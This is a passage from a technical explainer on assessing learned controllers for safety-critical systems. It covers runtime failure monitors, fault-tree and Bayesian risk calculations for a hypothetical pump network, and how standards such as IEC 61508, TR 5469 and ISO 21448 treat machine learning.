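Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated a similar limit for their robot arms, counting only lost time. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves the rest of that attempt, while a false alarm adds a reset and a new attempt. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would lose more time than it saved if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0 to 3.3% of the attempts that would have succeeded. One real monitor, with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, made the average task take longer than having no monitor. The real monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons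 on standard measures of detection and timing, but none of 15 comparisons based on lost time. The limits would be less strict for failures that injure people, because catching one would bring a larger benefit.

An earlier study of drones, *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022), also found that some monitors did well on their own measures but added little to the safety of the whole system.

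Some systems have no safe way to stop. A car that brakes hard for an imaginary obstacle may be hit from behind. Terrosi and colleagues describe such crashes as frequent in road tests of some self-driving cars, but their simulation left them out, so it overstates the monitor's benefit. An aircraft on final approach can't stop. If its monitor rejects the runway position, the crew needs another way to land or enough height and fuel to go around. Dario and colleagues conclude that needless rejections still make the monitors they tested unsuitable for safety-critical use.

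Ground-collision avoidance limits unnecessary interventions by acting late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a predefined fallback manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up. The system has to intervene only when that manoeuvre is about to become impossible, so it can leave low but recoverable flight alone. Acting this late leaves little margin, so an error in the terrain map or the predicted climb can make the manoeuvre start too late.

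## How does a learned controller enter a probabilistic safety assessment?

A plant rarely depends on one safeguard, so the miss probability of the pump's network doesn't by itself give the plant's risk. A probabilistic safety assessment estimates how often an accident will happen by combining the rate of demands with the failure probabilities of everything that should respond to them. It normally uses diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from a demand and branches at each safeguard, according to whether it works or fails. A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to the combinations of faults that can cause it.

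### Two trees for the pump

Suppose the plant has a second line of protection, a conventional trip that shuts off the heat source through its own logic and switches. It fails on one demand in 100. The pump's channel has the hardware PFDavg of 0.0083 from the discussion of proof tests, and its network misses one demand in 200. A monitor catches 90% of these misses. It starts the pump itself, whereas the monitor in the earlier examples handed over to trip logic. The pump's channel and the conventional trip read from the same sensing line, and a fault in this line defeats both with a probability of 0.0001 per demand.

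With one demand every ten years, the event tree has four branches:

| Sensing line | Pump channel | Conventional trip | Frequency per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Not needed | 0.099 | Pump cools the plant |
| Works | Fails | Works | 0.00087 | Trip shuts off the heat |
| Works | Fails | Fails | 0.0000088 | Overheating |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | 0.00001 | Overheating |

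The two overheating branches add up to about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or one accident in roughly 53,000 years.

The failure probability of the pump channel in these branches comes from a small fault tree:

channel fails = hardware fails OR (network misses the demand AND monitor misses the error)

An OR gate needs only one of its inputs to occur, while an AND gate needs all of them. The channel's failure probability is therefore about 0.0083 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0088. The AND gate is consistent with *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), which defines a safety-related failure as a wrong model output that later processing doesn't sufficiently compensate for.

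An analyst can also combine everything into one fault tree and reduce it to minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of events that together cause the accident. The pump has three. A sensing fault is enough by itself, a hardware failure needs a failed trip as well, and a model error needs both a failed monitor and a failed trip:

0.0001 + 0.0083 × 0.01 + 0.0005 × 0.01 = 0.000188 per demand

Simple addition slightly overestimates the total because it counts a demand twice when two cut sets occur together. This rare-event approximation is always an upper bound (Jahanian, *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, 2025). For the pump, the difference is negligible.

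Jahanian also describes three common ways to model a basic event, which is an event that the tree doesn't break down further. A "dormant" event is a latent failure. In his example, a valve with a yearly test is unavailable 0.66% of the time. A "failure-repair" event is detected at once, so the part is unavailable only during the repair. A relay with a failure rate of 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and an eight-hour repair is unavailable for less than one part in a million. The third type, which includes model errors, has a fixed probability and no rate. Analysts often use it for conditions that let other events cause the accident.

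### The assumption that matters most

In the calculation so far, model errors contribute less than 3% of the risk. This is reassuring only if the conventional trip fails independently of the network. In general, the probability that two events both occur is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Let c be the probability that the conventional trip fails, given that the network and the monitor have both missed the demand. The accident frequency is then

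0.1 × (0.000183 + 0.0005c)

If the trip fails independently of the network, c is 0.01, the trip's ordinary failure probability. If it fails on the same inputs as the network, c is 1.

| Change to the example | Accidents per year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Network misses ten times as many demands | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Monitor catches 14% of the misses instead of 90% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Trip fails on every demand that the network and monitor miss | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
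| Same, and network misses ten times as many demands | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Same, and monitor catches only 14% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Shared sensing fault ten times as likely | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

As long as the trip is independent, a much worse network or monitor hardly affects the result. If the trip fails on the same inputs as they do, the accident frequency is 3.6 times as high, and the quality of the network and monitor matters a great deal. A tenfold error in the probability of a sensing fault would also be serious, but plants can estimate that probability from their records of sensor failures, while few will have any measurement of c.

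Shared misses are quite plausible here. Slow losses of flow make up 0.8% of the pump's demands but 96% of the network's misses. A conventional trip that reacted too late to every slow loss could still have an overall failure probability of 1%, so the assessor could not detect the problem from that figure. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, wants assessors to treat AI as a dependent failure mode instead of assuming independence.

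The same problem exists without any network. In Jahanian's example, the total failure probability is 0.000045, and 95% of it comes from two redundant valves both failing. This figure assumes that the valves fail independently. If 5% of valve failures affected both valves, those shared failures alone would have a probability of 0.00033, about seven times the original total.

Valiaveedu also suggests how to obtain numbers for the tree when the network's weights are fixed. Engineers would test the network separately in each range of inputs and describe each failure probability by a beta distribution, which shows how uncertain the estimate is. The paper's table for these values is blank, so the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose a test includes eight slow losses, the network misses five, and every miss rate was equally plausible beforehand. The miss rate for slow losses then has a 90% chance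 of being between 35% and 83%, which puts the network's overall miss probability between about 0.0030 and 0.0068. If the trip's misses are independent of the network's, the accident frequency stays at about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year across this range, but if the misses are shared, it runs from 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.7 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the network and the trip on the same slow losses would therefore improve the assessment more than estimating the network's miss rate more precisely.

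### Should software have a failure probability at all?

Many engineers would object to including a model error in the fault tree and giving it a probability. Braband and Schäbe describe the traditional view that software is deterministic and has only systematic errors, and that following the development requirements of the safety standards reduces these errors to an acceptable level. On this view, the fault tree contains only hardware failures, and the probability of a software failure is in effect zero.

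There are good reasons for this view. Assigning a probability does not remove faults the way careful reviews and tests do. Nobody can measure in advance how often unknown faults will cause failures, and a figure such as 10⁻⁴ may look as well founded as a relay's failure rate when it is only a guess. With such a figure, a company might also try to make up for poor software development with better valves.

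These reasons are weaker for a trained network. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) point out in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components toward accordance with functional safety standards* that such a component can give wrong outputs even if a reliable process produced its design and code. A good process therefore doesn't justify setting the probability of model errors to zero. Leaving these errors out of the pump's tree would give 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year, almost the same as before. It would give the same figure if the trip shared the network's misses, although the true figure would then be 6.8 × 10⁻⁵.

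Nuclear assessments already include a failure probability for software. According to Shorthill and colleagues, the current approach takes a bounding estimate from the SIL 4 band, which they consider too pessimistic for safety-critical digital systems. That estimate would be far too optimistic for the pump's network, which misses fifty times as many demands as the band's upper limit of one failure in 10,000. An assessor can't give a network the probability of a carefully developed conventional program just because both are software.

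### Charging model errors to the failure budget

Braband and Schäbe would keep the numerical limits of the standards and make model errors use up part of them. A SIL 1 function may fail on at most one demand in ten. In their example, 0.05 of this 0.1 goes to hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm. They then divide the algorithm's share again:

0.05 = α + 2γ, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

Here α is the probability of a dangerous misclassification, calculated with cautious values for the mean and spread of the data. Because those values come from a limited sample, the true mean and the true spread each have a probability γ of being worse than their cautious values, hence the factor of 2. The sum treats the classifier as always failing if either value is not cautious enough, which is pessimistic but simple.

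The pump's channel leaves much less room for uncertainty. Its hardware uses 0.0083 of the 0.01 that SIL 2 allows, and the misses that get past the monitor use another 0.0005. That leaves 0.0012 for uncertainty, or 0.0006 for each of two estimated values, so engineers would need 99.94% confidence in each. For SIL 4, dividing the limit of 0.0001 in the same proportions as in the SIL 1 example would require 99.999% confidence. Few data sets could support that, and the calculation still assumes a normal distribution.

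The budget prevents a supplier from claiming a safety level on hardware figures alone. It also works at an OR gate, because the probability that at least one of several failures occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, even if the failures are dependent. It can mislead at an AND gate, because two networks that each stay within their budget may still miss the same demands. The proposal therefore needs a separate estimate of shared failures wherever a design relies on redundancy.

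### A failure rate from the spread of the outputs

Morikawa and Matsubara take their method from IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for sensors that protect people. They apply it to a network that measures the distance to an object. The error is acceptable within a certain range, and the probability P of staying in that range must satisfy

P > 1 − L/D

where L is the permitted frequency of dangerous failures per hour and D is how often per hour the function has to act. For SIL 3 the specification requires P to exceed 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. With the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, this corresponds to four requests an hour.

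If the errors follow a normal distribution, the acceptable range must extend about 5.6 standard deviations to each side. A network whose distance errors have a standard deviation of 10 cm would then meet the requirement if the machine can tolerate an error of 56 cm. The method is attractive because engineers could estimate the standard deviation from a few hundred measurements.

This method can also easily give a badly wrong answer. Suppose one measurement in 1,000 comes from difficult conditions, such as low sun, in which the errors are five times as widely spread. The overall standard deviation rises by only about 1%, too little to notice in a few hundred measurements. But the probability of an error larger than 56 cm rises to about 0.00026, roughly 10,000 times the limit. If engineers don't assume a distribution, they would need about 120 million independent measurements with no dangerous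 errors to show at 95% confidence that the network meets the limit.

Morikawa and Matsubara acknowledge some of the difficulties, including a lack of experience with the method. They want each industry to discuss whether the specification applies to learned systems, and say the balance between the required performance and the acceptable range needs more detailed study. The method is probably most useful as an early check, since a network that fails it even under a normal distribution needs no further testing.

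### Why a reliability curve decayed with use

Shorthill and colleagues, at Idaho National Laboratory, tried to get a reliability figure from the score that their monitor, DARE, gives each output. The score is r = Qμ, where Q is the network's success rate on its training data and μ measures how close the current readings and output are to nearby training points. They treated r as the probability that the output is correct, and continued with the usual steps for hardware:

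1. The failure rate per input is λ = 1 − Qμ.
2. In reliability theory, λ is also the rate at which the reliability R falls, relative to its current value. With u for the number of inputs so far, λ = −(1/R) × dR/du.
3. Solving this equation, with R = Q before the first input, gives R(u) = Q e^(−(1 − Qμ)u).

For a network with a perfect training record and a typical closeness of 0.95, R is e^(−0.05u). It falls to 37% after 20 inputs and to less than 1% after 93. At one reading a minute, the pump's network would reach 93 inputs in about an hour and a half.

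Shorthill and colleagues rejected the curve for two reasons. It fluctuates, because each new input has its own μ, and an input identical to a training point returns R to 100% no matter how many inputs came before it. It also declines with use, although software doesn't wear out.

The decline comes from step 2. For a relay, λ is the rate at which a working part breaks and stays broken, so R(u) is the probability that it still works. A network that gets one input wrong isn't broken and may get the next one right. If μ is constant and the inputs are independent, the formula approximates the probability of getting through u inputs without any error. That probability falls as u grows, just as the chance of throwing no six falls with the number of throws. But a fault tree needs the probability of failure at the next demand.

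Their replacement is R = Q × (average μ), which is a constant 0.95 in the example. This removes the decline but not the more basic problem that closeness to training data isn't a probability of success. In one simulated loss of flow with hotter fuel than in training, some correct estimates had scores near zero because no similar training points existed. If an assessor entered 0.95 in the pump's tree, the network would have a miss probability of 0.05, ten times the assumed value, only because its inputs were slightly unfamiliar. Before using a score this way, engineers would have to measure how often outputs with that score are correct. Shorthill and colleagues call their estimate preliminary and possibly incomplete, since it includes only training performance and data coverage.

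### Probabilities from defects and human mistakes

The laboratory's main methods deal with ordinary software. They add software failures to a hardware fault tree and sort them into four kinds of unsafe control action. A program may fail to act, act when it should not, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue an action for too long or stop it too soon. For the pump, a missed demand is a failure to act.

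Bao, Shorthill and colleagues (2022), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, describe two methods for estimating the probabilities. ORCAS is for software with plenty of test data. It estimates how likely defects of each class are to remain after development, and then how often such defects lead to each kind of unsafe action:

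P(fails to act) = sum over defect classes of P(fails to act given the defect) × P(defect)

For the first factor, Shorthill and colleagues used a language model to sort 4,096 defect reports from three database programs, and kept the 3,526 that it could classify clearly. About 44% of algorithm defects made the program fail to act, compared with 6% of timing defects. A program with a 0.0001 probability of an algorithm defect and a 0.00005 probability of a timing defect would therefore have a probability of about 0.000047 of failing to act. The model's classifications matched those of two researchers on 66 of 85 reports, and those of one researcher on 63 of 86 reports about OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program. It is uncertain how well the behaviour of databases represents that of reactor protection systems.

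BAHAMAS is for software with little test data. It estimates how likely people are to make a mistake in each task during each phase of development, allowing for reviews that catch some of the mistakes. A Bayesian network, described below, turns these estimates into probabilities for the four kinds of failure.

Neither method, as described, covers the errors of a trained network. The pump's network misses slow losses because its training data contained too few of them, not because its code is defective. ORCAS could cover the program that scales the readings and loads the weights, and BAHAMAS might in principle treat data collection as another task in which people make mistakes, but someone would then have to determine how often a gap in the data causes a dangerous error. Bao and colleagues list AI-aided control under future applications, and the 2024 report analyses trained models separately,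 using the method based on DARE. The tree needs an estimate of the network's own miss rate. The methods of Dong and colleagues come closer to providing one, and they include templates for the safety argument that has to support it.

The laboratory's model of common-cause failures transfers more easily. It builds on the beta-factor method, in which a fixed share of a component's failures affects every redundant copy. Shorthill and colleagues first group components by what they have in common, such as inputs, functional requirements or design. For each group n,

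Q_CCF,n = φₙ × Qₙ

where Qₙ is the probability of a shared failure if nothing prevents it, and φₙ is the fraction that remains after any defences. The results for all the groups add up to the component's total probability of a common-cause failure.

Two copies of the pump's network given the same readings have a φ of 1, because they miss exactly the same demands. In the earlier example of two separately trained networks, the second missed 49% of the demands that the first missed, so φ would be 0.49. The laboratory chooses φ from features of the design because its method is for systems with little data. For networks, engineers can measure φ by running both networks on the same demands.

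Different suppliers don't guarantee a low φ. Shorthill and colleagues recall that in 1990, four mathematical programs from different companies, written in different languages, produced the same incorrect results. They also analyzed a reactor and found that the system that shuts it down and the one that starts emergency cooling used two of the same four processors. An assessor should look for this kind of link between the pump's channel and its conventional trip before assuming that c is 0.01.

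### Updating the assessment during operation

The fault tree gives an average over all demands, but some conditions are more dangerous than others. A Bayesian network can take current conditions into account. Each node stands for a variable and has a table with the probability of each of its values, given every combination of values of the nodes that influence it. The probability of a complete set of values is the product of the matching entries, one from each table. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) notes that Bayesian networks generalise fault trees. An OR or AND gate is a node whose table contains only zeros and ones.

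When a measurement arrives, Bayes' rule updates the other nodes. Suppose a detector of unfamiliar readings raises a flag on 60% of the demands that the pump's network misses and on 5% of those it handles. With a flag, the miss probability rises from 0.005 to

0.6 × 0.005 / (0.6 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995) = 0.057

Without a flag, the value falls to 0.0021. An operator could use the higher value that applies with a flag as a reason to start the pump early. But if the flag already triggers the monitor in the fault tree, the assessor can't count its benefit twice.

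Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, apply this idea to a simulated platoon, in which automated vehicles follow one with a human driver. An image classifier reads traffic signs and so determines the speed limit. The assessment then runs in a loop:

1. A program called SafeML compares the colours in the current picture with those in the training pictures of the sign that the classifier reported. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match another.
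2. Repeated random sampling shows whether the distance could be due to chance. If the probability of this is 1% or less in any of the three colour channels, SafeML marks the classifier's answer as unreliable.
3. The Bayesian network combines this mark with the vehicle's speed, the distance to the vehicle in front and the quality of the sensor readings.
4. It calculates probabilities for six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure", and each state has a recommended response.

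The effect of a mark is large. The table compares the probabilities of three of the six states, with the other sensor readings unchanged:

| SafeML result | Speed | Fully safe | Elevated risk | Critical ML failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | Within the reported limit | 42% | 15% | 4% |
| No mark | Above the reported limit | 10% | 32% | 4% |
| Mark | Within the reported limit | 2% | 13% | 54% |
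| Mark | Above the reported limit | 3% | 18% | 42% |

Without SafeML, the assessment could not detect a misread sign. Arshadizadeh and colleagues report that its output was still "fully safe" when the classifier misread the speed limit and the vehicle was exceeding the actual limit. With SafeML, "critical ML failure" became the most probable state in all eight marked cases, and the vehicle switched to a more cautious form of cruise control.

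However, two of those eight marks were false alarms, because the classifier had read the sign correctly. This may be partly because SafeML compares a single picture with a whole collection. An ordinary photograph taken at dusk has a much narrower range of colours than thousands of photographs together, so it can look unusual even if the training data contain many like it. Arshadizadeh and colleagues consider the false alarms acceptable because the fallback is not disruptive, and they acknowledge that SafeML also misses some errors. They selected the cases mainly from pictures that the classifier had got wrong, so the results don't show how often either kind of mistake would occur in normal driving.

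The practical meaning of a 54% probability of "critical ML failure" is also unclear. The experiment compares the probabilities of states, not the number of collisions, and the model gives "fully safe" a probability below 50% even when every reading is normal. The ranking of the states may help in choosing a response, but an assessor couldn't put these percentages into a fault tree.

Engineers could check the pump's updated probabilities against its record of simulated demands. About 5.3% of demands raise a flag, so the weighted average of the two updated values is 0.053 × 0.057 + 0.947 × 0.0021 = 0.005, which matches the miss probability in the original tree. If the network missed noticeably more than 5.7% of the flagged demands in a fresh set, the tables in the Bayesian network would be wrong, and the operator's risk estimate would be too low when the readings were unfamiliar.

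## Which safety standards allow a learned controller, and on what evidence?

Before a plant can install the pump's network, the network's failure probability must fit the fault tree, and an assessor must check the design against a standard, usually IEC 61508 or a version of it for one industry. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, before most methods for testing and verifying trained networks existed.

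### The IEC 61508 entry on artificial intelligence

Part 3 of IEC 61508 grades software techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). It gives "artificial intelligence – fault correction" a dash at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. According to Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a dash means that the standard makes no recommendation, while "not recommended" means that it advises strongly against the technique and that a developer who still uses it should justify the choice. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* treats these grades as the standard's guidance on AI in general.

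Engineers disagree about whether this entry excludes a trained safety function. On the strict reading, it does. Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition does not permit artificial intelligence, and *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) describes AI as previously forbidden in industries that follow the standard. On the narrow reading, the entry covers only programs that help a system cope with its own faults, for example by choosing a new configuration after a sensor fails. It wouldn't apply to the pump's network, which doesn't do that. Part 7, which describes the techniques, gives the narrow reading some support. According to a passage that Analog Devices quotes from it, AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system".

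The age of the text also supports the narrow reading. IEC (2000), an earlier edition of Part 7, cites a 1980s paper on using AI techniques to make software safer. Much of the AI of that time consisted of symbolic programs, which reason with explicit rules. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) treats such programs as mostly open to ordinary verification, unlike trained networks. The entry was probably not written with trained networks in mind.

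But the narrow reading doesn't help the pump's network much, because the rest of the standard still applies. Lundteigen's reasons for the strict reading come from its general requirements for software:

- The software must be correct according to its specification, but a trained network has only the specification implied by its training data.
- It must be free of design faults, but nobody can review a network's weights the way they review code.
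- It must be simple enough to understand and verify fully.
- It must behave predictably at every demand, but gaps in the training data can cause unexpected behaviour.

Even the strict reading isn't absolute, since Lundteigen also says that a developer can justify using a technique that is "not recommended". On either reading, the developer of a SIL 2 network needs a justification that the 2010 edition doesn't describe.

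The next edition may change this. IEC's 2025 draft of the definitions part adds terms for artificial intelligence, but defining these terms doesn't by itself permit a learned controller. Lundteigen still treats the 2010 edition as current in a chapter that cites industry guidance from 2026.

### What IEC 61508 already accepts as evidence

Even for conventional equipment, IEC 61508 doesn't accept a calculated probability of failure on demand (PFD) by itself. Lundteigen explains that the industry wanted "brake pads" against optimistic calculations, so the standard also limits the SIL that a design can claim. One limit depends on the safe failure fraction, which is the share of failures that are either safe or detected:

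SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU)

Here λ_S is the rate of safe failures, λ_DD the rate of detected dangerous failures and λ_DU the rate of latent ones. For complex equipment, which includes most programmable controllers, the limits are:

| Safe failure fraction | One channel | Two channels, either one enough |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
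| 90% to 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| Above 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

Suppose the pump's controller has 10⁻⁷ latent failures per hour and 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ safe or detected ones. Its safe failure fraction is 85%, so a single controller is limited to SIL 1, although the pump channel's hardware PFDavg of 0.0083 is in the SIL 2 band. Better diagnostics could raise the fraction to 90%, which would allow SIL 2. Adding a second controller would also allow SIL 2, even if it ran an identical copy of the network and missed the same slow losses of flow, because the limit protects against optimistic hardware figures and not against model errors.

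Operating history is closer to evidence about model errors. IEC (2000) allows developers to reuse software without extensive new verification if it has an unchanged specification, at least a year of service in different applications, a known demand profile and no safety-related failures. It also gives sample sizes for limiting the rate of other failures, with 300 runs supporting a limit of 10⁻² per demand at 95% confidence and 690,000 runs supporting 10⁻⁵ at 99.9% confidence. Both figures follow from the earlier formula for failure-free operation.

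The standard therefore recognizes numerical claims based on operation. But IEC adds that an operating record is rarely sufficient by itself, and that it counts only for functions that have been exercised in operation. Its example is a self-test for hardware faults, which years of service don't prove if no hardware fault occurred. Similarly, ten years without a demand don't prove that the pump's network would respond correctly to one.

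Lundteigen cites a suggestion by the certification company exida that hardware should accumulate 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. A thousand copies of the pump's network would take 3.4 years to reach this total and would face about 342 demands in that time. That is slightly more than the 299 failure-free demands needed for the SIL 2 limit, but the network in the example would probably miss at least one of them. Plants could collect this record safely by running the network disconnected from the pump while trip logic stays in control. Lundteigen warns that any software upgrade can invalidate field data, which would include this record.

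A "safety bag" avoids much of this difficulty. IEC describes it as an independent computer, built to a different specification, that keeps the main computer's actions safe without checking whether they are correct. The bag has to meet the appropriate SIL. This approach suits the cooling-tower controller, because the safety claim can rest on a conventional trip while the network regulates the temperature. It doesn't suit the pump's network, because a bag that could determine when the pump must start would itself be trip logic.

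### How TR 5469 sorts uses and technologies

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, is the first international guidance that connects AI with IEC 61508. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. Ladkin notes that courts may still treat such documents as a guide to good professional practice, so a company that ignores it takes a legal risk.

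As an example of a classification, ISO/IEC (2024) combines a usage level with a technology class. The usage level depends on the AI's role:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example in the pump's plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make its decisions automatically | The network starts the pump |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network reports a drifting sensor to a technician |
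| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that decides automatically | An AI program helps to write the trip logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that doesn't decide automatically | An AI program helps to write an alarm display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network regulates normal cooling and so changes how often demands occur |
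| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it | A network forecasts electricity use on another computer |

The technology class depends on what engineers can show about the AI. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II can't meet them fully, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. At level D the existing standards are enough for every class, because the separation provides the protection. At all other levels, Class II needs extra requirements and Class III has no accepted route.

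Parts of a single controller can fall into different classes. In the example from TR 5469, the software libraries that carry out a network's calculations can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. The class of the pump's network depends on the argument its developers can make. Class II seems defensible for fast losses of flow, because the network is small enough for formal verification and the developers can describe those losses precisely. For slow losses, they have neither a precise requirement nor enough examples, which suggests Class III. An assessor who classified the whole network by its performance on common demands would overlook the slow losses, which cause most of its errors.

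The introduction to TR 5469 warns that repeated training on common cases can steer a model away from rare but real ones. The report's scheme allows learning during operation only at level D.

This restriction affects one of Ladkin's main examples. He argues that TR 5469's description of AI doesn't fit adaptive control. In that description, a model contains knowledge, and an ordinary algorithm queries it to produce an output such as a prediction. In NASA's NF-15B research aircraft, the network was part of the controller itself, in a feedback loop that commanded the actuators. Ladkin concludes that the report's considerations don't automatically apply to such systems.

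The objection is weaker for a network with fixed weights, because engineers can treat the weights as the model and the multiplications as the algorithm, whether the output is a prediction or a command to start a pump. The objection applies more strongly to a controller that changes its weights during operation, but the scheme already keeps such controllers out of safety functions.

TR 5469 also describes three protective designs, which *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) summarises from a draft. The system can switch to a conventional back-up when it detects unsafe conditions, or a supervisor can restrict the network to safe actions. If neither is possible, several networks vote. Voting is the weakest option for the pump, because separately trained networks tend to miss the same hard demands. The recommended ways to make the networks differ include using separate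 teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors. Different sensors probably offer the most protection.

### From guidance to requirements

A technical specification can set requirements, and one, TS 22440, is in preparation under the same title as TR 5469. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will contain requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional functions that protect against AI, and for AI used in development. Engineers are to use it with existing functional safety standards, so it will add to IEC 61508 instead of replacing it. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* assigns the guidance to Part 2, and Part 3 will give examples.

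Part 1 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* entered the work programme in May 2024. ISO/IEC lists 11 April 2026 as the close of voting on a committee draft of Part 3. A committee draft can still change considerably, so a supplier can prepare for these documents but shouldn't base a certification plan on their current wording.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, classifies software that performs a safety function as a safety component. Suppliers of learned safety functions for machines may therefore have to demonstrate conformity before the standards specify how.

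### Road vehicles

The car industry separates harm caused by faults from harm that occurs when everything works as designed. ISO 26262 covers faults, and ISO 21448 covers performance limits, such as a camera's inability to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. Annex D of ISO 21448 deals with machine learning. A model error fits ISO 21448 far better than it fits the categories of IEC 61508, because it can occur without a broken part.

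Under ISO 21448, manufacturers should look for the conditions that trigger such errors, test the vehicle in known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones. They also set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and have to justify it. The criterion can be numerical, such as an accident rate compared with that of human drivers, but the standard has no table of permitted model-error rates corresponding to the SIL bands. Showing by driving alone that a vehicle meets a strict criterion would take the hundreds of millions of miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

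ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, and ISO plans to divide it into parts. It extends the required evidence to data sets, training, verification of the trained model and monitoring after release, and requires an argument that connects them. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence. According to its 2019 draft, conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle. An assessor can use such a standard to find gaps in an argument, but still has to judge whether 3,000 simulated demands or 300 runs on a test rig are enough.

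### Aviation and railways

Aviation guidance depends partly on how much authority the system has. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes systems that assist people, those that work in a team with people, and those that are more autonomous. Its 2024 guidance covers the first two. Applicants have to define the operating conditions and show that the training and test data represent them. They also have to test the network on separate data, examine its robustness, verify it again on the hardware that will run it, and plan for monitoring during operation.

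EASA also asks for a quantified bound on how well performance carries over to new inputs. For a fixed network and n independent test cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound with 95% confidence:

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(3/(2n))

Reducing the last term of the bound to 0.001 takes 1.5 million test cases. If the network makes no errors, 2,995 cases are enough to support the same limit, but neither result comes near the 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour that civil aviation requires. The bound is useful for exposing an overfitted network, which has learned its examples too closely, but it can't show that a network meets that target. Authorities have to rely mainly on the development process, as they do for conventional software, but there is much less evidence that such a process works for trained networks.

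The aviation bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint process standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that contain AI. Egawa and Mariani listed it in 2022 as AS6983.

The railway sector is accepting AI more cautiously. *Railway Applications*, a draft 2026 amendment to the European software standard EN 50716, would explain that the standard's table of techniques, which includes an entry on AI and machine learning, is mainly for designing safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. It would also give examples of AI in areas that are not safety-critical. In the terms of TR 5469, the amendment would encourage uses at levels B, C and D but offer no route to level A1.

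### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have more experience with numerical claims for protection software, and the British regulator already asks for statistical testing. Showing that a trained network meets a target of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand would take about 30,000 failure-free demands, nearly all of them simulated.

Guidance specific to machine learning is less developed. In *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants*, a literature review for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, Håkansson and Blackett (2025) found a clear lack of guidance on which methods and data suit which application, and recommended common guidelines and safety requirements. Developers should show that their data are good and plentiful enough, validate the models under varied conditions, make them easier to explain, and check that operators can rely on them.

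These are sensible headings for a safety case, but they don't set acceptance limits. Many of the uses in the review, such as detecting faults early or advising operators, leave the final decision to a person. Evidence that is good enough for an advisory system may be far too weak for a network that starts a pump by itself. The Swedish authority sees no need for specific further research in the short term and plans to follow developments. The report presents the views of Håkansson and Blackett, which are not necessarily the authority's.

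### Certified controllers and learned functions in use

An existing certificate shows how much a learned controller would have to match. Lundteigen describes an ABB safety controller that the testing company TÜV SÜD has certified for the process industry. The certification covers work processes, which ABB documents in a safety manual, as well as hardware reliability. Programmers may write functions up to SIL 3 in structured text, one of the permitted languages, but only without loops. The pump's network normally calculates each layer in a loop, so a programmer would have to write out all 5,000 multiplications one by one. The result would still be as hard to understand as the weights.

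Ladkin says that learned functions in safety-related systems are used in controlled "test" circumstances, even on public roads. The NF-15B's engineers relied on extensive simulation to verify its network, and the aircraft flew with a human pilot over a sparsely populated desert. These conditions limited the harm an error could do, so the flights didn't need the low failure rate that an airliner would.

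Learned controllers have often been allowed on public roads mainly on the condition that a driver watches the system. Ladkin recalls two fatal accidents in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise an obstacle and the driver didn't react. In an assessment, the driver would be the second safeguard at an AND gate, and the failure probability assigned to the driver would need to allow for inattention after hours of uneventful driving.

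In 2018, an experimental Uber vehicle killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her, but the software kept reclassifying her during the last five seconds. Volvo, which made the car, had installed an automatic braking system that could have acted as an independent safeguard. Uber had disabled it in favour of its own system, which braked only a fraction of a second before the collision.
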